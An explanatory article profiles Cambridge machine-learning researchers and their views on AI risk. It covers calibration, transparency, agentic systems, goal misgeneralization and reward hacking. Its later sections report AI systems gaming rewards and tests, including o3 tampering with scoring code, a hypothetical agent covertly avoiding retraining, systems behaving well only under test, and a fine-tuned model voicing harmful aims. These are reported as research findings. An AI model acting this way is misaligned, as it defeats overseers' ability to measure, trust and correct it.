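# Leaders of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group and their positions on AI safety

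## The group and its senior professors, Zoubin Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen

The Machine Learning Group in the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering studies how computers can learn from data. It belongs to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, which also studies how brains learn. Zoubin Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen, Adrian Weller and David Krueger have all led research in the group and have played very different roles in the public debate over the dangers of AI.

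In that argument, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Many of those who fear extinction from AI do so because they think alignment is hard and a very capable system with the wrong goal would be difficult to stop.

The lab studies brains and machines together because living things still adapt better than computers do, and the University of Cambridge hopes that understanding how they do so will help engineers. In the university's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory*, the department defines the group's field as all aspects of probabilistic machine learning. Group members apply their methods to neuroscience, bioinformatics, finance, social networks and other fields listed in the university's *About Us*.

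Rasmussen, who came to Cambridge in 2007, heads the whole lab, and the group's own page lists no separate head. In August 2026 the lab's website listed eleven research teams by their leaders' surnames, including those of Ghahramani, Rasmussen and Weller. Ghahramani has been a fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, since 2009. Weller was working at the university by 2015. Krueger ran a group there from 2021 to 2024 and has since left.

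### Probabilistic machine learning and why it bears on safety

Probabilistic machine learning means building models that use Bayes' rule to say how sure they are of each prediction. The rule tells a reasoner how far to change its mind when new data arrive:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The prior, *P(h)*, is how plausible the hypothesis seemed before seeing the data. The likelihood, *P(D | h)*, is how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by *P(D)*, which makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one, gives the posterior. The posterior is the updated belief, and it serves as the prior for the next batch of data. In a lecture at Oxford, Ghahramani (2017) compared the prior to a bet that the modeller must place on everything unobserved before looking at the data.

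Training a neural network normally means searching for one setting of its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that fits the data well, then using only that setting to make predictions. A Bayesian model instead averages the predictions of all the settings it considers, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The model is confident where the plausible settings agree. They tend to disagree far from the training data, and a wide spread in their predictions is a sign that the average is unreliable.

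An example shows what the method adds to a test score. Suppose one model gets 9 of 10 test cases right and another gets 900 of 1,000, so both score 90%. Assume that before the test, every true accuracy between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely (a uniform prior). After *k* right answers in *n* tries, Bayes' rule then gives an estimated accuracy of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 10/12, or 0.83, for the first model, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 901/1,002, or 0.90, for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.01. There is about a one-in-three chance that the first model's true accuracy is below 0.8, but practically no chance that the second's is. A hospital that needs at least 80% accuracy could use the second model if its patients resemble the test cases, but should have a doctor check the first model's answers.

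The same reasoning applies to individual cases, and it matters for safety because a model that can estimate its own uncertainty can defer to a person. If a wrong diagnosis does fifty times as much harm as taking up a doctor's time, the model should hand over any case in which its chance of error exceeds 2%. That rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A model that puts its chance of error at 1% but errs one time in ten will keep cases it should hand over. Researchers in this tradition therefore stress calibration, which means that events a model rates at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. Ghahramani's example was a self-driving car that puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 0.1. He wants that number to mean 10%, so that the car can act on it.

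Calibration has limits as a safeguard. Nobody can compute the full average over the weights of a large network, so researchers approximate it, and the approximation can be overconfident. The posterior also assigns probability only to hypotheses included in the model. If all of them are wrong, more data can increase the probability assigned to a wrong answer.

Good probabilities guard against honest mistakes, but they leave a deeper gap on existential risk. A system could forecast the world superbly and still pursue a goal that nobody intended, and its forecasts would then help it do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has tried to close this gap by making the machine uncertain about its goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. His proposal is contested, and it extends the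 probabilistic approach beyond ordinary calibrated prediction.

### Zoubin Ghahramani

Ghahramani made the general case for this way of working in a 2015 review for the journal *Nature*, "Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence", and covered the same work in the Oxford lecture two years later. His argument starts from the claim that learning is a form of inference under uncertainty. A weather forecaster, for example, faces noisy instruments, influences that the model leaves out, and doubt about the model's parameters. Ghahramani holds that probability theory can express all of these, and that it is as basic to uncertainty as calculus is to rates of change. In principle, the two elementary rules for adding and multiplying probabilities are enough for learning, because Bayes' rule follows from them.

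Ghahramani illustrated how Bayesians choose between theories with two imaginary biologists who have rival models of how genes are regulated, one with 17 adjustable parameters and one with three. If each biologist tunes the parameters to fit the data, the bigger model will nearly always look better. A Bayesian instead compares how probable each model made the data, averaged over all its possible parameter settings before any tuning. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so it can give only a modest probability to the one that occurred. The comparison therefore penalizes complexity automatically, an effect Bayesians call Occam's razor.

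In the lecture, Ghahramani also listed complaints about deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and had by then begun to dominate the field. He said the networks needed a lot of data and computing power, were awkward to train, represented uncertainty poorly and were hard to interpret. He dwelt on how easily a carefully altered input can make a network give a wrong answer with great confidence. He could accept mistakes, he said, but "it's not okay for it to be really confidently making mistakes", because users then cannot tell when to trust the answer. He gave medicine and self-driving cars as examples. He thought researchers could combine neural networks with probabilistic methods, and traced attempts to do so back to the late 1980s.

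Ghahramani himself wanted to automate machine learning, and found it ironic that the field depended on well-paid people adjusting systems by hand. His Automatic Statistician project searched through many possible models of a data set, picked a good one and generated a five-to-ten-page report explaining the findings in plain language. He presented it as the opposite of a black box. A system that explains its model to people and reports its uncertainty is a recognisable safety ideal, and Ghahramani was working on it before most of the current public debate began. But the dangers he described in the lecture were of particular products failing their users, and he did not connect systems being confidently wrong to human extinction or to people losing control of AI.

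The field then largely took the opposite approach. Its most capable systems are very large neural networks, and few of them do anything like the full Bayesian average. The problem he described remains. Google DeepMind, the AI company where he now works, devoted a podcast episode to him in August 2026, and the producers complained in its description that today's AI usually answers "with unwavering authority" even when it is wrong. According to the podcast directory Moon FM (2026), the conversation ranged from confidence and correctness to future research and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). The producers left open whether better machine uncertainty is a missing piece in improving AI, a question as much about making AI more capable as about making it safe.

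Ghahramani has worked close to AI policy several times. He was the first Cambridge director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI research, according to the biography in MIT Technology Review's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. He was also deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies what AI may do to society. ELLIS's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, a profile from a European network of AI researchers, lists that post alongside his job at Uber. The ride-hailing company had bought Geometric Intelligence, a start-up he co-founded. He worked at Uber from 2016 to 2020, helped set up its AI laboratory and became its chief scientist.

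In 2020 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, and he was promoted to vice president of research in 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. He later led Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. That year he also chaired the UK government's independent Future of Compute review, which examined how much computing power the country needed and recommended buying much more, including for AI research. As of August 2026 he was a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and still a Cambridge professor.

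These posts do not show what Ghahramani thinks about existential risk. The compute review concerned national capacity, and a centre that studies AI's effects employs people who disagree about them. Ghahramani is not a prominent voice on the subject. Others at Google DeepMind have stated their views plainly, but neither their views nor the company's statements can be taken as his. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement, a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, and told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero", but declined to estimate a figure.

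### The 2015 open letter and the Asilomar principles

The first widely signed letter on AI safety was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter has more than 11,000 signatures. Its list of prominent signatories includes Weller, described as a Cambridge AI researcher, but not Ghahramani or Rasmussen. That list has fewer than a hundred names, so their absence is not evidence that they refused to sign.

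Signers of the letter agree that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, and that there are concrete directions to pursue now. The letter comes close to defining alignment when it says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it does not use the word "extinction". It partly attributes AI's recent progress to the spread of probabilistic and statistical methods, the Cambridge group's specialism. Its signatories include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its development stops, and Yann LeCun, who has dismissed such fears. Signing the letter therefore shows an interest in safety research, but not how large the signer thinks the danger is.

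The 23 Asilomar principles, which the institute published in 2017 after a conference in California, are more demanding, and several deal directly with advanced AI. They call for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic or existential risks, and for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. Under the principles, development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety as they compete, and nobody should assume a firm upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Someone who endorses the principles accepts existential risk as a serious subject for policy, but does not necessarily put a probability on it or favour halting any research. The principles are recommendations and contain no means of enforcement.

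### Carl Rasmussen

Rasmussen shares Ghahramani's scientific outlook and has applied it to a different danger. He is best known for his work on Gaussian processes and wrote the standard book on them, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), with Chris Williams. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It weights every curve of a chosen general kind by how well that curve fits the data, rather than selecting just one. Each prediction comes with an error bar, which is narrow close to the data and widens further away.

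That makes it one of the clearest examples of a model that indicates where its predictions are uncertain. Rasmussen is also chief scientist of Secondmind, a Cambridge AI company. His broader interest, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Carl Edward Rasmussen*, is decision making under uncertainty, and he applies it to climate policy as well as to machines. On his university home page, *Carl Edward Rasmussen*, he lists machine learning and climate change as his two subjects and says he does not fly for work because air travel "destroys the habitability of earth".

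Rasmussen's main contribution to climate policy is a scheme for countries to cooperate in pricing carbon. *The Themis Mechanism* (Rasmussen, 2025) treats the atmosphere as a limited resource that belongs equally to everyone and that people overuse because nobody charges them for it. Each year countries would join at a known price per tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, and at the year's end each would report its average emissions per person. Countries above the average for all members would pay those below it. For example, if three member countries of equal population emit 14, 5 and 2 tonnes per person, the average is 7. At $50 a tonne, the first would pay $350 per inhabitant, the second would receive $100 and the third $250. Members would then set the next year's price by the median of an open vote, which stops any one country from pulling the price up or down with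 an extreme bid. The price would start at zero so that joining costs nothing at first, latecomers would owe payments back to the first year, and countries that stay out would face trade barriers.

Rasmussen designed Themis to avoid what he sees as the failings of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments make unenforceable promises about a decade ahead, and because the UN climate talks require unanimity, a few countries can weaken what the rest want. Themis replaces promises with yearly payments on actual emissions and lets willing countries go ahead without the others. He concedes that policing the emissions reports may be hard and that the scheme needs a large membership from the outset. Securing that membership is the harder of the two. Low emitters gain from joining as soon as the price rises above zero, but the countries whose membership matters most are those that would pay. They would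 stay partly because of the threat of trade barriers, which other members would have to be willing to impose.

The proposal contains nothing about AI, and Rasmussen does not state on his home page or in his policy profile whether he thinks AI endangers humanity. He may think the risk is small, or he may think it is serious but leave it to others while he works on a danger already under way. His connections do not establish his view either. He took his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, with whom Ghahramani also did postdoctoral work, and Fortune reports that Hinton now puts the odds of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. The former students and postdocs listed on Rasmussen's page include Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who went to the AI safety organisation FAR AI, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who has since written on how people could gradually lose influence to AI.

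## Adrian Weller and trustworthy machine learning

Adrian Weller has gone further than Ghahramani or Rasmussen in linking his own research to existential risk, although only in general terms. He works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make models fair, explainable, robust, private and safe to rely on. He joined the Machine Learning Group in October 2014 after a doctorate at Columbia University, according to the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller*. Ghahramani advised him in the group. Weller had earlier held senior jobs in finance.

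### Posts and influence

Weller is Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and holds a publicly funded fellowship for trustworthy machine learning, so he has considerable freedom to choose what he and his students work on. He also runs the Trust and Society programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which gives him influence over research outside engineering. He advises Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and co-directs a programme on human-centred machine learning for the ELLIS network.

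Weller has also advised governments. According to a longer university biography, also called *Adrian Weller*, he used to sit on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, and belonged to the UNESCO expert group that drafted the organisation's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. He was also one of two specialist advisers to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. A speaker in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) called both advisers "invaluable". The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that, after a ten-month inquiry, the committee concluded that the government must build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment. That conclusion is the peers' own, since advisers help them understand the evidence but do not vote on the recommendations.

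Weller's position at the Alan Turing Institute is less certain. Two University of Cambridge biographies online in mid-2026, one on the university's AI site and the other titled *Dr Adrian Weller*, describe him as the institute's head of Safe and Ethical AI. Neither is dated, and such pages are not always kept current. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, still describes him as director of the institute's AI programme, a job he has left.

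In October 2025, after a series of resignations, the institute launched a programme focused mainly on defence, national security, health and the environment, as Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Its public funder then judged its value for money unsatisfactory. In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and the funder wanted a plan by September 2026. If Weller still holds the post, he probably has less room there for general work on AI ethics than before.

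### What he has said about existential risk

Weller's most direct statement on AI safety is a short answer on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Adrian Weller*. Asked why he cares about AI existential safety, he replied that he is passionate about trying to make the development and use of AI "safe and ethical". He gave as examples of relevant research the institute's workshops in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, other workshops he had organised, and his many papers on trustworthy machine learning.

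He therefore regards trustworthy machine learning as a contribution to existential safety. But he did not say how AI might cause a catastrophe, how likely that is or whether anyone should slow AI development. His signature on the 2015 open letter does not show his views on these questions. Signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerns extinction, would be stronger evidence. Weller is not among the few dozen signatories displayed first, but hundreds of others signed, so he may have signed too.

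He is more definite about responsibility. In 2020 the Daily Telegraph published his comment article under the headline "Humans can't escape accountability for decisions made by artificial intelligence". He was also one of 19 authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper examines how governments could use control over AI chips to see who is building powerful systems and to restrict dangerous uses. This topic is much closer to the debate over extreme risks than most of his work, though a paper with so many authors cannot show which measures Weller himself would support.

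### Who explanations are for

Weller's best-known argument about explanation is sceptical. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), a workshop paper later retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, lists eight purposes people have when they ask for AI to be transparent. An engineer wants to find faults. Someone refused credit wants to check the decision and perhaps challenge it, and an investigator wants to trace what a driverless car did before a crash. A company may want an explanation that keeps customers using its product or persuades them to buy something. Such an explanation is addressed to the customer but benefits the company, which Weller thought invited manipulation.

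His evidence was a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. With no reason given, 60% of people let them in. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did, almost as many as the 94% who accepted a real reason. Weller feared that companies could soothe users with empty reasons too. But the empty reason helped only with small favours. When the researchers had many pages to copy, it worked no better than giving no reason, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how people react when a computer refuses them a mortgage.

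True information can do harm even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Weller borrowed an example from the mathematician Frank Kelly, in which six cars must cross a road network by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, with a delay of 10*x* when *x* cars use it, and a long road, with a delay of 50 + *x*. The cars split evenly, so every journey takes (10 × 3) + (50 + 3) = 83 units of time.

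The drivers then learn of a shortcut that lets them use both narrow roads and skip the long ones. Its delay is 10 + *x*. The first driver to try it takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units, a small gain, and others follow. Traffic settles at two cars on each old route and two on the shortcut, which puts four cars on each narrow road. Every journey now takes 92 units, and no driver can save time by switching alone. All six would be better off if they had never heard of the shortcut. The example concerns public information rather than explanations of a model's decisions, so it supports only Weller's modest conclusion that transparency is not always good.

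He also argued that people should not confuse transparency with the safety it is supposed to provide. If a driverless car passed demanding tests, as aircraft autopilots do, and very rarely crashed, society might reasonably use it without fully understanding it. He warned that full disclosure could also help people game a system. Security researchers have long distrusted protection that depends on secrecy, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies lessons from their field to common arguments against openness in AI.

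Weller then helped investigate who was using explanations in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019; presented in 2020) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and they described what they needed. The other 30 or so discussed how their organisations had used such tools. Most explanations went to the engineers who built the models, to help them find faults, and few reached the people affected by the decisions. Of the eight deployments tabulated, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers, and none served the public.

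Interviewees kept explanations inside the organisation because they often clashed with what experts knew, took too long to compute, or risked exposing private information. The clashes sometimes arose because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. The sample was not random, since most of the organisations that had used the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Such organisations probably take explanation more seriously than most, which makes the finding more striking.

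Both studies predate today's chatbots and agents, and the deployments in the interview study involved tasks such as predicting loan repayment and detecting smiles. But the disagreement over purposes continues. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people building systems out of several language models wanted transparency for different reasons, including letting others reproduce their results, passing audits and winning users' trust.

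Weller has also studied how a model can hand over cases it is unsure of, the problem discussed in the previous section. With Varun Babbar and Umang Bhatt, he studied assistants that give an expert a short list of possible answers instead of a single one, and leave some cases entirely to the expert. Their 2022 experiments, with 120 participants, suggested that people and machines did better together with the lists than with a single best guess. Experts found the lists more useful when the system also deferred on some cases.

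His recent papers are mostly about reasoning. The bibliography *Adrian Weller* lists papers from autumn 2025 on how people think through unfamiliar problems, how language models evaluate games, and which mathematics problems people and models rate as interesting. Another, *ExoPredicator*, is about helping robots plan. Two years earlier, Weller and his co-authors had named planning as one of the things that make AI systems harder to control.

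### Systems that act on their own

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which has 22 authors including David Krueger, treats agency as a matter of degree and identifies four features that increase it, especially in combination. For example, someone writing a literature review with a search engine must still choose the queries, read the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

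This example best shows underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. A system that publishes its review online has a more direct impact than one that gives a student a draft to check. Goal-directedness means the system acts as if it were built or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as the number of readers. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that depend on one another or looks far ahead, for instance by choosing what to read now based on what it will write later. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it is autonomous rather than agentic in the paper's terms because it follows a fixed routine that affects only the product.

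They used "agency" in this narrow sense, without suggesting that machines are conscious or to blame for what they do. They left responsibility with people, which fits Weller's Telegraph article. But they rejected the idea that developers fully control what they build, and expected commercial and military competition to produce more agentic systems even without a technical breakthrough. That forecast has held up well, as supervising software agents is now part of many programmers' work and the subject of research such as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

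Some of the harms they foresaw would build up slowly. A recommendation system that plans ahead has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged. It could do this without any single recommendation looking harmful. Governments and companies might also hand decisions over to AI one after another, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer govern themselves collectively. Krueger later developed this worry under the name gradual disempowerment. Alternatively, power might become concentrated in the few companies able to build the largest systems.

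Other harms come from the pursuit of goals itself. In reward hacking, a system scores better on the measure it is trained on while doing worse at what its designers wanted. An AI player trained to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Many different goals also give a system reason to acquire money or avoid being switched off. Chan and colleagues cited an experiment in which further training by reward made a language model express such aims more often, but they warned that expressing an aim is not the same as acting on it.

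### Does this research reach systems with their own goals?

A serious objection to treating trustworthy machine learning as protection against extreme risks is that neither fairness tests nor most explanations in use are designed to find out what a system is ultimately trying to achieve. Fairness tests compare how a model treats different groups, and most explanations account for one decision at a time. For example, a sales agent might learn that complaints lead engineers to retrain it. It could then treat every group of customers equally and give a true reason for each recommendation, while steering unhappy customers away from the complaints form. A reviewer could approve every decision without noticing that the agent was trying to avoid retraining.

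Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that analysing a single decision is probably not enough to understand a long series of decisions, and that a system trained on the right objective may still do something quite different in a new environment. The gap looks wider in light of the earlier interview study, in which no interviewee had deployed a technique for explaining a model as a whole.

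Their proposed remedies are weaker than their account of the problem. They suggest audits, simulations, better documentation and research into how systems reach their goals, but concede that a study which finds no harm does not prove a system safe. Proving safety is harder still if the system can recognise a test, since its goals may then favour behaving well until the test is over. Weller's comparison with aircraft autopilots fails here because an autopilot has no goals that passing a test would serve. Krueger has since gone further and called testing and interpretability inadequate.

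The paper's proposals for regulation are less open to the objection, because they do not depend on understanding the system's goals. Governments could track and limit the computing power used for training, or keep systems above a certain level of agency out of fields such as energy, finance and the military. But there was no agreed measure of agency, and a ban on use in particular industries would not prevent a system from causing harm during training. The paper shows that researchers concerned with fairness and accountability can take goal-seeking systems seriously, but not that their usual tools would keep such a system under control.

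The paper also does not argue that AI could cause human extinction. It comes closest to existential risk where it describes all humans losing power, though the authors insist that this would result from human choices and is not inevitable. It is also unclear how much of the argument is Weller's own. The authors marked who did most to set the project's direction and who did most of the writing. Krueger is among the three credited with the direction, and Weller has neither mark.

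## What David Krueger's Cambridge group found, 2021 to 2024

David Krueger came to Cambridge in 2021 and set up a research group on deep learning and alignment. On his page at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, he said he was interested in any work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI, including work outside machine learning. Unlike Ghahramani, Rasmussen and Weller, he put extinction at the centre of his research. Much of his group's work was about how a machine can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

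### Funding, members and what happened after Krueger left

Much of the early money came from donors who shared Krueger's concern. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work meant to protect humanity's long-term prospects, granted up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, run by the same grantmakers, dates the award to 15 February 2021. Adam Gleave explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on that round of grants, *May 2021* (2021). The lab had only about two graphics processors per student, scattered over many small machines, and a student told Gleave that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time. Applicants from abroad had also missed most scholarships, because Krueger's job offer came after many of the deadlines.

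Gleave thought that only one academic lab, at Berkeley, had enough people working on technical AI safety at the time, and he wanted students to have more choice. He worried that there might soon be plenty of supervisors, which would make the new group less influential. He thought the short-term benefits alone only just justified the grant.

Larger sums followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million for the group from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The first $120,000 would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund under an agreement between the two funds. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety, recommended $250,000 over four years.

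The team consisted of doctoral students, interns and affiliated researchers. Lauro Langosco, Usman Anwar and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote or co-wrote its main papers. Krueger was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Fazl Barez as an affiliate of both the centre and Krueger's lab.

Krueger left for the University of Montreal in 2024, but several of the collaborations continued. His page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he joined, lists later papers with Anwar on making networks forget data, and with Krasheninnikov and a former intern, Joschka Braun, on steering language models. He is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students. Nobody in the Cambridge lab has clearly taken over his programme. Of the three other leaders, Weller works closest to alignment, though he calls his field trustworthy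 machine learning.

### Goal misgeneralization: the right skills and the wrong goal

A system can fail in a new setting by becoming incompetent or by competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The researchers met through AI Safety Camp, and Krueger joined after they had put a first version of the paper online. He proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments. The final version appeared at a leading conference in 2022.

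The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, an arcade game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

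The team compared the failure rates with how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. The trained agent missed less often, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely. Failures fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variety reduced them further.

A second test showed that "go right" described only part of what the agent had learned. The agent has two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to keep moving right, even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

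The mazes produced similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It continued to rely on location until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region around the corner. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a failure depends on what the designer wanted.

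Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They test whether the agent's path is better predicted by assuming that it is seeking some goal or that it is following fixed responses. They call a failure goal misgeneralization when reward is low but the goal-seeking explanation fits better. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of goal-seeking of 0.9999 for an agent heading to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that had lost its way. The calculation needs a list of possible goals in advance and quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the method can't readily be used to test a chatbot.

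*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a system that plans with a biased idea of reward may do more harm as it gets better at predicting the world. It also repeats a speculative example from another paper on goal misgeneralization, which conjectured that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, answered questions about committing crimes because it had learned the wrong goal, not because its reward was badly specified.

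Varied training can fail to prevent goal misgeneralization when the informative cases are rare. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, and ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. But on that one level, the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible score and its own, is the whole reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Krueger and his co-authors proved that an agent that nearly maximizes average reward can still misgeneralize, while one that minimizes its worst expected regret cannot. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

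These experiments used games and small networks trained from scratch. A large language model is trained on enough text to infer that the coin matters in a coin game, so it might not make the same mistake. In the closest parallel so far, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code. Unlike in CoinRun, the training rewarded bad behaviour, but the model's wide knowledge of human values did not stop that behaviour from spreading beyond code.

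### Reward hacking: when a proxy can mislead

Reward hacking occurs when the reward itself is flawed, as with the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned a different goal even though the reward was correct. Reward hacking was a familiar idea before Krueger's group took it up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes, and predicted that such tricks would become more common as agents grew more complex.

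Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Krueger and Krasheninnikov were the two Cambridge authors. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

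$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose a robot's owner values a clean kitchen at 3, a clean bedroom at 2 and a clean hall at 2, but the robot receives a simpler proxy reward of 3, 1 and 1. Cleaning only the kitchen instead of the bedroom and hall raises the proxy reward from 2 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3, so the pair of rewards is hackable. With unlimited time, the robot would clean all three rooms, which is best on both measures. The proxy leads it to make the worse choice when its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

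A proxy reward can look safe until the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, not the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. But if it can act at random, it could switch from cleaning only the kitchen, which earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, to cleaning only the attic when a coin lands heads, which earns an average of 0.5 on both. That switch raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

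The central theorem generalizes this. Suppose the set of policies includes every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of some policy in it. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is hardly a simplification, and one that scores them all equally gives the robot nothing to learn. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with near-best proxy scores, because that set also includes every sufficiently small change to some policy in it.

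The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every reward function has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later proved a safety result by comparing just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best under the repaired reward.

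Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even one that would never arise in real training. They gave the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score badly on the proxy and very well on human values, but the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning its task. They also noted that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and that developers had so far usually managed to avoid the problem in practice. They advised learning behaviour from an imperfect reward only in a controlled setting, and checking the result before using it.

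Krueger later worked on the more practical question of how far a low error on test data guarantees good behaviour. A paper listed by Mila examines this for reward models, which developers train to predict what people will approve of. If a reward model's error is sufficiently low, training a system to score well on it will not go badly wrong. But how low the error must be depends on the data, and for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data on which the training can still go badly wrong. Keeping the trained system close to its starting point, as developers commonly do with chatbots, does not remove the problem.

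Evidence from large models has made the worst case look more plausible. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to speed up a program, found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timer. METR caught o3 cheating in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set where it mostly could not. The opportunity to cheat evidently matters a great deal, and the theorem does not account for it. When METR asked, o3 acknowledged that users would not want this behaviour, so it had not cheated because it misunderstood what people intended.

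### The 2024 agenda

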